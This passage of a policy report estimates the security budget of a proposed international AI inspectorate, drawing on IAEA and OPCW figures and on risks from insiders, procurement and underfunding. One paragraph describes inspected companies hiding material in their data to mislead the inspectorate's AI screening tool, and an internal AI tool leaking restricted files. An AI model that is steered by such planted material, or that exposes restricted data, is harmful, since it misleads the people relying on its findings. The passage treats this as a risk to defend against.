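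The main objection to holding less data is that it makes later investigations harder. Suppose an engineer reveals in 2030 that a company trained a forbidden model in 2028. An inspectorate that had archived the original data could re-examine it, while one that had kept only a "pass" result would know only that the company had passed a particular test, which might have been the wrong one.

Baker and colleagues offer a partial reply. When a finding is unclear, inspectors can first ask for an explanation and then examine the company more closely. If doubts remain, they can demand more detailed results, let more people see the data or, in extreme cases, require the company to switch off its chips during the investigation. The inspectorate would collect more information when it had a reason to, instead of collecting it from every company in advance.

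This works well for an ongoing violation but less well for one that ended two years ago, because it depends on the sealed data still existing. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping some data for only a few days to protect privacy, which would make the problem worse. They estimate that storing users' messages and a model's answers adds about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so cost is not the obstacle.

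A reasonable compromise would be to keep all the fingerprints for many years, a random sample of the sealed data for perhaps two or three, and the rest for a few weeks. A million 32-byte fingerprints take up only 32 megabytes. The inspectorate would still fail to solve some old cases that an archive could have helped it solve. That seems acceptable, because an archive could help only if companies and governments had agreed to fill it.

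### How AI changes attack and defence

AI affects both attackers and defenders. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from government, industry and research. They warned that AI helps attackers find weaknesses and attack on a larger scale, and that AI-written code can spread vulnerable software. But they expected AI to help defenders write safer code and check large systems. Some of them work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

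AI could make attacks much faster as well as more numerous. In 2021, several UN organizations looked for flaws in their software once a year or less often, which would be far too slow against AI agents that needed only half a day to find a way into an ordinary office network.

An inspectorate would still benefit from keeping its most valuable files on a network with no connection to its office systems, because agents that broke into the office network would then reach only routine correspondence. But separation alone would not stop a hostile state with years to work, which could also recruit an insider or tamper with equipment.

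AI also complicates RAND's scale, which measures attackers partly by the number of people involved. If ten people with AI agents can do the work of 100, a criminal group could mount something close to a class 4 operation, though without the state support. The most capable states already have enough people for such operations, so AI may change less for them. An inspectorate would then face more attackers at the level just below the top.

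Nevo reports that the share of companies with AI-powered security management systems rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. He still expects defenders in general to adopt AI tools more slowly than attackers, because defenders need to evaluate and approve each tool first.

Defenders can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A computer can check each proof. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted placed it among their ten most important priorities, and RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres relies on it for critical components. Formal verification usually takes specialists, so Nevo wants the US government to develop methods that other organizations can use. If AI could write the proofs, many more defenders could afford them.

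A proof of this kind rules out a particular type of failure under stated conditions. For example, it might show that no input up to a fixed size can make a program crash because of a memory error. It doesn't protect against a bribed employee, a tampered chip or a weakness that nobody thought to check for. RAND's 2024 report argues more generally that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another.

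An inspectorate could benefit from such proofs more than most organizations. It could choose a few small programs, prove important properties of them and then rarely change them. A UN agency with decades of old software would first have to replace much of it.

An inspectorate would need to be careful about using AI in its inspections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access can reveal restricted information to staff who should not see it. The companies under inspection would also supply the data that the tool reads, and could hide material in the data to mislead the tool. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliably detecting such material an unsolved problem, and require human review as well as automated screening. An inspectorate could use AI to choose which records to examine, but people should check the evidence before the inspectorate accuses a state.

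## What budget an AI inspectorate would need

An AI inspectorate would have to pay for isolated computers, guarded rooms and people who check evidence. Two of the main proposals for one describe its work in some detail but include no estimate of its security costs.

### What the proposals contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to keep states and companies from building AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips and coordinate monitoring of their use. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, a low enough threshold that the body might have to watch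 a great many sites.

An AI inspectorate would hold material that intelligence services would want. States would send it a register of their chip clusters at least every 90 days, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. It could ask for copies of models that developers trained under its supervision, and would run a protected channel for whistleblowers. Monitoring could include devices that let the Council disable chips remotely, and an intruder who took control of those devices could switch off data centres.

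The draft's article on AI training requires the body to maintain "robust security practices". Members of the Executive Council would fund the body through assessed contributions and adopt its budget by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the budget. The articles that create the body and define its monitoring give no staff number, budget or security cost. The body's size is also hard to infer because the two governments would do part of the checking themselves, probably at their own expense.

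*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, published online in July 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would start smaller. The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would develop in five stages, beginning with tests of new models by national AI safety institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Regulation would focus on five to ten very large companies. Inspectors might examine only a few randomly chosen racks of chips to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

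Belfield recognizes that inspections could leak information and recommends pilot projects to find safe procedures. He gives no staff number, budget or security cost for the agency.

Early proposals for an AI inspectorate can understandably leave out security costs, since governments would negotiate the budget later. But the cost of security depends on what the inspectorate holds, which governments would decide when they wrote the agreement. If they considered security only afterwards, they might have an archive they couldn't afford to protect.

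Work from 2026 helps with budgeting methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines methods that governments could introduce within about a year to enforce export controls. It considers direct costs, such as staff and technology, and the burden on companies, but assesses them qualitatively rather than modelling them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a publicly accountable body approve the budget of a fund for AI evaluators, and that companies pay on a sliding scale. Their proposal covers who approves the budget but not its size.

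### What the IAEA and the OPCW spend

The closest comparisons are with the two bodies that already inspect states for dangerous technology. One of them, the IAEA, has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification, according to its *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). It needs another €40.2 million for verification that the regular budget does not cover, and hopes to get this from voluntary contributions.

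| Organization and period | Amount | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2026 | €442.1 million | The whole regular budget |
| IAEA, 2026 | €171.4 million | Nuclear verification, excluding major investments |
| IAEA, 2026 | €11.5 million | The central ICT programme |
| IAEA, 2026 | €8.0 million needed, €1.7 million funded | Investment in ICT infrastructure and information security |
| IAEA, 2015–2018 | €41 million | New ICT for nuclear inspections |
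| OPCW, 2026 | €82.9 million | The whole budget |
| OPCW, 2026 | €1.75 million | A fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security |

None of these amounts is a complete security budget. The €11.5 million also covers ordinary computing, and probably leaves out the separate ICT office of the department that runs inspections. The €8.0 million includes new network equipment and moving the IAEA's administrative software to the cloud.

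The IAEA has funded only about 22% of that €8.0 million from its regular budget, and hopes donors will pay the rest. It expects to need €96.7 million for the same purposes between 2026 and 2035. It also wants €8.4 million in 2026 to replace equipment and software used in inspections, including surveillance systems, but has funded none of it. So even an established inspectorate with a budget of hundreds of millions relies on voluntary contributions for much of this work.

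The €41 million is the best available figure for the cost of modernizing an inspectorate's computers. Between 2015 and 2018, the MOSAIC project produced more than 20 new applications for the IAEA's inspectors and analysts. The IAEA (2018) reported that it employed 150 in-house professionals and kept confidential information in a separate computing environment. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018) describes a move from 20-year-old mainframe technology to a system with configurable controls on who can read what.

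It is unclear what the total includes. It may leave out an earlier phase, which ended in May 2015 and, according to the IAEA, moved more than 60 million records to a new system. If all 150 professionals had worked full-time for three years, €41 million would come to only about €91,000 per person per year, with nothing left for equipment, so either many of them worked on MOSAIC part-time or the total leaves out some salaries. The true cost may have been higher, but much of the money bought better software for inspectors and would have been worth spending even without any threat from hackers.

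The OPCW set up its security fund in November 2018, seven months after the Netherlands expelled the Russian team that had parked beside its headquarters. The OPCW (2025) allotted the fund €1.75 million for 2026, about 2.1% of that year's budget, and nothing new for 2027. The fund already had €4.1 million, which the OPCW had committed or was about to commit. Cybersecurity gets only part of the spending, because some is for better physical security after demonstrators forced their way into the building in December 2021. But the ordinary budget may also pay for some security staff, and the EU agreed in June 2021 to support the OPCW's cybersecurity programme (Council of the European Union, *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2021/1026*, 2021, in Polish).

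The €1.75 million came from a cash surplus for 2023. Such surpluses have mostly been dues that arrived too late for the OPCW to spend in the intended year. This source is convenient because no government has to pay more, but the amount doesn't depend on the threat, and the fund might get less if every member paid on time.

Security also competes for money with the work it protects. The OPCW planned 210 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India's *Agenda 10(e)* regretted the lower number and argued that the OPCW could afford 241 without a larger budget. The security fund did not necessarily cause the lower number, but a government that mainly wants inspections may well see the fund as easier to cut.

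Figures from the International Criminal Court and the EU are less useful for estimating the budget. The €27 million pledged for the Court prosecutor's technology supports investigations. The EU estimates that it needs 75% more cybersecurity staff, but a percentage increase can't be applied to an inspectorate that starts with none.

### Why a percentage fails a small body

Governments might give security a fixed share of the budget to avoid making a detailed estimate. If an inspectorate had $50 million a year, spent 10% of it on ICT and spent 10% of the ICT budget on security, its security budget would be $500,000. That share of ICT spending would look generous because it exceeds the 7% industry average that UN officials have cited.

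The inspectorate would need about 5.3 employees to have one analyst watching its network at all times. This is because a year has 8,760 hours, and we assume each employee works 1,650 of them after holidays, training and sick leave. At an assumed full cost of $200,000 each, these employees would cost $1.06 million, more than twice the entire security budget.

| Total budget | Security budget at 1% of the total | Monitoring seats it could pay for |
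|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500,000 | Less than half |
| $106 million | $1.06 million | One |
| $500 million | $5 million | Almost five |

The rule fails because much of the cost of security doesn't shrink with the organization. A network with 200 laptops needs someone on duty overnight just as much as one with 5,000. A larger organization produces more alerts and needs more analysts, but the first analyst takes up a much smaller share of its budget.

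Sharing a monitoring centre would make ordinary email cheaper to monitor, but the inspectorate would still need to monitor its most sensitive files itself.

A cybersecurity budget set as a percentage of the total budget also doesn't reflect what the inspectorate holds. At 1 percent, two inspectorates with budgets of $50 million would each get $500,000 for cybersecurity, even if one held only a list of data centres and the other held copies of the world's most valuable AI models.

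### An estimate from the parts

A better method is to list the work and estimate the cost of each part. The estimate below has two cases.

In the low case, the inspectorate has 200 employees, one building and a budget of $50 million. It holds declarations, verdicts, digital fingerprints, signing keys and a few reports from insiders, and leaves companies' data sealed on site. This is close to Belfield's approach.

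In the high case, the inspectorate has 1,000 employees, two main sites and a budget of $250 million. It monitors data centres continuously and keeps much of the data, as Scher and colleagues' draft might require. The IAEA's inspection work is on a similar scale, with more than 900 people, according to Aparo's *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*.

| Yearly cost | Low case | High case |
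|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1.5 million | $6.0 million |
| Threat hunting | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Secure engineering | $2.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Vetting and insider protection | $0.8 million | $6.0 million |
| Secure premises | $1.6 million | $9.2 million |
| Equipment checks | $1.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Outside testing | $0.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Reserve for rebuilding | $1.0 million | $6.0 million |
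| **Total** | **$9.0 million** | **$51.6 million** |

The quantities and unit costs are assumptions, except where a source appears below. The most important assumption is that a security specialist costs $200,000 a year, including pension, insurance and office space. As a rough check, nuclear verification costs €171.4 million for 900 people, or about €190,000 each, but that includes travel and equipment. So $200,000 is probably high for an average employee, though it may be low for a specialist whom AI companies also want to hire.

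The low case includes one monitoring seat on the isolated network and about $440,000 for software and a shared service for office email. The high case includes four seats and $1.75 million for software.

Threat hunters search for intruders who have not set off any alarm. For example, they might notice that an administrator's account opened files on a day when the administrator was on a plane. The low case has three threat hunters and the high case has 12.

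Engineers would build the isolated systems, manage the signing keys and keep the number of programs small. The low case has eight engineers and $400,000 a year for equipment, and the high case has 40 engineers and $4 million a year. MOSAIC's cost averaged about €13.7 million a year over three years, so $12 million is at least plausible for a large inspectorate.

The inspectorate would vet each employee again every five years. In the low case, it would vet 40 people a year at $10,000 each and employ two specialists to look for signs of bribery, blackmail or misuse of access. In the high case, it would vet 200 people a year at $20,000 each and employ ten specialists. The higher cost per person allows for more checks in several countries, whose governments may not cooperate.

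Guards account for most of the cost of premises. In the low case, two positions staffed around the clock require 10.6 guards, or $1.06 million at $100,000 each, and secure rooms add $5 million spread over ten years. The high case has eight positions and $50 million for construction. The IAEA expects to need €7.8 million between 2026 and 2031 to improve physical security at its Vienna headquarters, which other UN organizations also use. That figure is a poor guide to the price of a new building because it covers improvements to an existing complex.

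Equipment checks would include taking apart a sample of new devices and examining laptops that inspectors bring back from abroad. The low case has three specialists and $400,000 a year for laboratory work and devices that cannot be reused. The high case has 15 specialists and $3 million.

The low case includes two outside tests a year at $250,000 each. The high case includes $1.5 million a year for smaller tests and a $10 million exercise every four years. RAND's rough spending limit for the second-highest class of attack is also $10 million, so the exercise could come fairly close to a real operation by a capable intelligence agency.

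After a serious breach, the inspectorate might have to replace every computer and issue new keys. The low case assumes a 10% chance of this each year at a cost of $10 million, which averages $1 million a year. The high case assumes a 15% chance each year at a cost of $40 million, close to the cost of MOSAIC.

The inspectorate's first year would cost about $24 million in the low case and $147 million in the high case, much more than these yearly figures. It would have to finish its secure rooms and vet its first employees before handling secrets. It would also need the whole reserve at the start, because setting aside $1 million a year would leave it with only $2 million if a breach happened at the end of the second year.

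Security is 18% of the total budget in the low case and 21% in the high case. This is far more than the OPCW's fund receives, even as a share of the budget. The OPCW probably pays for some guards and security staff from other budget lines, which would explain part of the difference. The estimate also assumes a more determined attacker, and it may be too high. An actual budget would need price quotes from builders and suppliers, and advice from people who have defended similar systems.

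Even with the high-case budget, the inspectorate could not count on stopping the most capable states every time. The yearly cost in that case is about a twentieth of the $1 billion that RAND allows for a single operation of the highest class. Both cases therefore include threat hunters and a reserve.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Added yearly cost, low case | Added yearly cost, high case |
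|---|---|---|
| Secure engineering costs twice as much | $2.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Specialists cost $300,000 instead of $200,000 | $2.1 million | $9.8 million |
| A serious breach is twice as likely | $1.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Construction costs twice as much | $0.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Vetting each person costs twice as much | $0.4 million | $4.0 million |
| One more monitoring seat | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |

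Salary and engineering costs matter most. They are also hard to predict, because governments would have to know what the engineers must build and what competing employers will pay in a few years.

The choice of what data to hold affects the security budget more than any single row does. If the small inspectorate kept a central archive of companies' secrets, it might need the engineering, threat hunting and breach reserve of the high case, even with only 200 employees. Its security would then cost $25.8 million a year, more than half of its $50 million budget. Leaving the data sealed on site would save the inspectorate $16.8 million a year, but would shift some of that cost to the companies that store the data.

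AI could lower some of these costs. If an AI system sorted alerts reliably, one analyst might do the work of three. This would save the most in the high case, where the inspectorate might then need fewer than four seats. In the low case, it would still need 5.3 people to keep one person on duty. The inspectorate could leave the night shift to an AI system, but somebody would have to decide in advance what the system may do without human approval, such as disconnecting a server during an inspection.

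### Whether enough money would be enough

Suppose governments paid the full amount. The argument that this would solve the problem has four steps:

1. Known measures can protect an inspectorate against the most capable states.
2. Money can buy the people, equipment and buildings that these measures require.
3. The inspectorate could spend the money in time.
4. Governments would keep paying for as long as the inspectorate exists.

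Each step is open to doubt, but the doubts differ in strength.

The main evidence that a large budget might not keep an inspectorate's information secure comes from breaches at well-funded national agencies. The US National Security Agency had a budget of more than $10 billion in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of its secret documents. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave a collection of the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2017. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An inspectorate would have similar records on its staff, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to bribe or threaten.

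These cases show that a large budget does not guarantee security. They are weaker evidence that a small inspectorate would fail, because Snowden and Schulte were insiders in very large organizations. If one employee in 10,000 steals secrets in a given year, an agency with 30,000 employees has about a 95% chance of at least one theft that year, while an inspectorate with 200 has about a 2% chance. The public also hears mostly about failures, so these cases don't show how many thefts such agencies prevented.

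The inspectorate's employees would come from rival countries, and some governments would try to place agents among them. If each of 200 employees had a 1-in-200 chance of stealing information in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 63%. Vetting would lower that chance by an unknown amount. Limiting what each person can read would make each theft less harmful, and that depends more on good design than on the size of the budget.

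The strongest objection to the second step is the difficulty of recruiting staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether the EU's AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI law, has enough expertise to govern AI agents, especially compared with specialized private organizations. It also cites a report that the EU was struggling to hire for the office's safety unit. Only two of the office's six units enforce the rules on AI agents, so its total headcount overstates the number of staff available for this work.

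Higher pay could help a small inspectorate. The low case has about 21 security specialists. Paying each of them $600,000 instead of $200,000 would add about $8.5 million a year and almost double the cost of security. Governments could afford this if they considered the agreement important.

An inspectorate built on the UN pattern could have the money for a specialist and still be unable to offer a competitive salary. The IAEA's Director General has capped staff costs at 75% of the operational regular budget, and they have already reached 74%. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) supports bringing IAEA benefits into line with changes across the UN system, but expresses hope that measures to contain health insurance costs will not make it harder to recruit and retain staff. Governments could exempt a few security posts from the usual pay scale, although other employees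 might resent it.

Higher salaries would not fully solve the problem of hiring staff in time. Scher and colleagues' draft gives states 120 days after the agreement takes effect to bring their larger chip clusters into declared facilities. If hiring and vetting a specialist takes nine months, nobody the inspectorate starts recruiting after the agreement takes effect will be ready when the registers arrive. National agencies could lend it staff, but those people would still work for their home agencies, some of which might be intelligence services. A better solution would be to start hiring and building before the agreement takes effect.

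The main difficulty with the third step is procurement. International organizations usually buy expensive goods through competitive bidding, which helps prevent corruption and overpayment. But a public request for bids can reveal which equipment an inspectorate plans to use. The cheapest supplier may also have an insecure factory, and a government may press the inspectorate to buy from that country's companies. If engineers find a flaw in a device that controls access to the archive, and the usual process for replacing it takes eight months, the inspectorate may remain exposed for that time even if it has the money for a new device on the first day.

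Governments could solve much of this by approving several suppliers in advance, keeping sensitive requirements secret and letting the security chief make emergency purchases up to a fixed limit. Auditors with security clearance could check those purchases afterwards. Member states would lose some control over spending, which is reasonable if the limit is low. Another approach is to build systems in-house, as the IAEA did for much of MOSAIC. This reduces dependence on suppliers but requires engineers who are hard to recruit.

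The OPCW can carry unspent money in its security fund from one financial period to the next, so it does not lose the money if a building project is delayed. But the fund exists only for limited periods, and in November 2025 member states had to extend it for another 24 months.

The fourth step may be the least realistic. The IAEA first proposed a 3.8% increase in its 2026 budget to keep up with prices, but member states agreed to keep it at the 2025 level. The EU supported the budget "in the spirit of consensus", but warned in its May 2026 statement that a series of such budgets amounts to real cuts and cannot continue indefinitely without affecting the IAEA's work.

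If prices rose by 3.8% a year and an inspectorate's security budget stayed at $9 million, after ten years it would buy only what $6.2 million buys today. The inspectorate would be more likely to leave a post empty, postpone a test or keep old equipment for another two years than to close its monitoring centre. Governments might not notice these cuts until after a breach.

Member states may also fail to pay what they have approved. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the European Union expressed strong concern that €124.2 million in dues to the IAEA was outstanding, an amount equal to about 28% of the 2025 assessment. If the same share of a $50 million budget were missing, the inspectorate would be $14 million short. Cancelling all its security spending would not cover the gap, but managers might still cut it first, because a cancelled penetration test is less immediately visible than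 a cancelled inspection.

The founding agreement could protect security funding by placing it in a separate account and raising it automatically with inflation. It could also require outside testers to report their results to a small group of security-cleared representatives of the member states. Member states would then have some evidence of whether the defences worked, as well as a record of what they cost. Because the test results would be among the most valuable files the inspectorate held, it should keep few copies and delete the details once its engineers had fixed the weaknesses.
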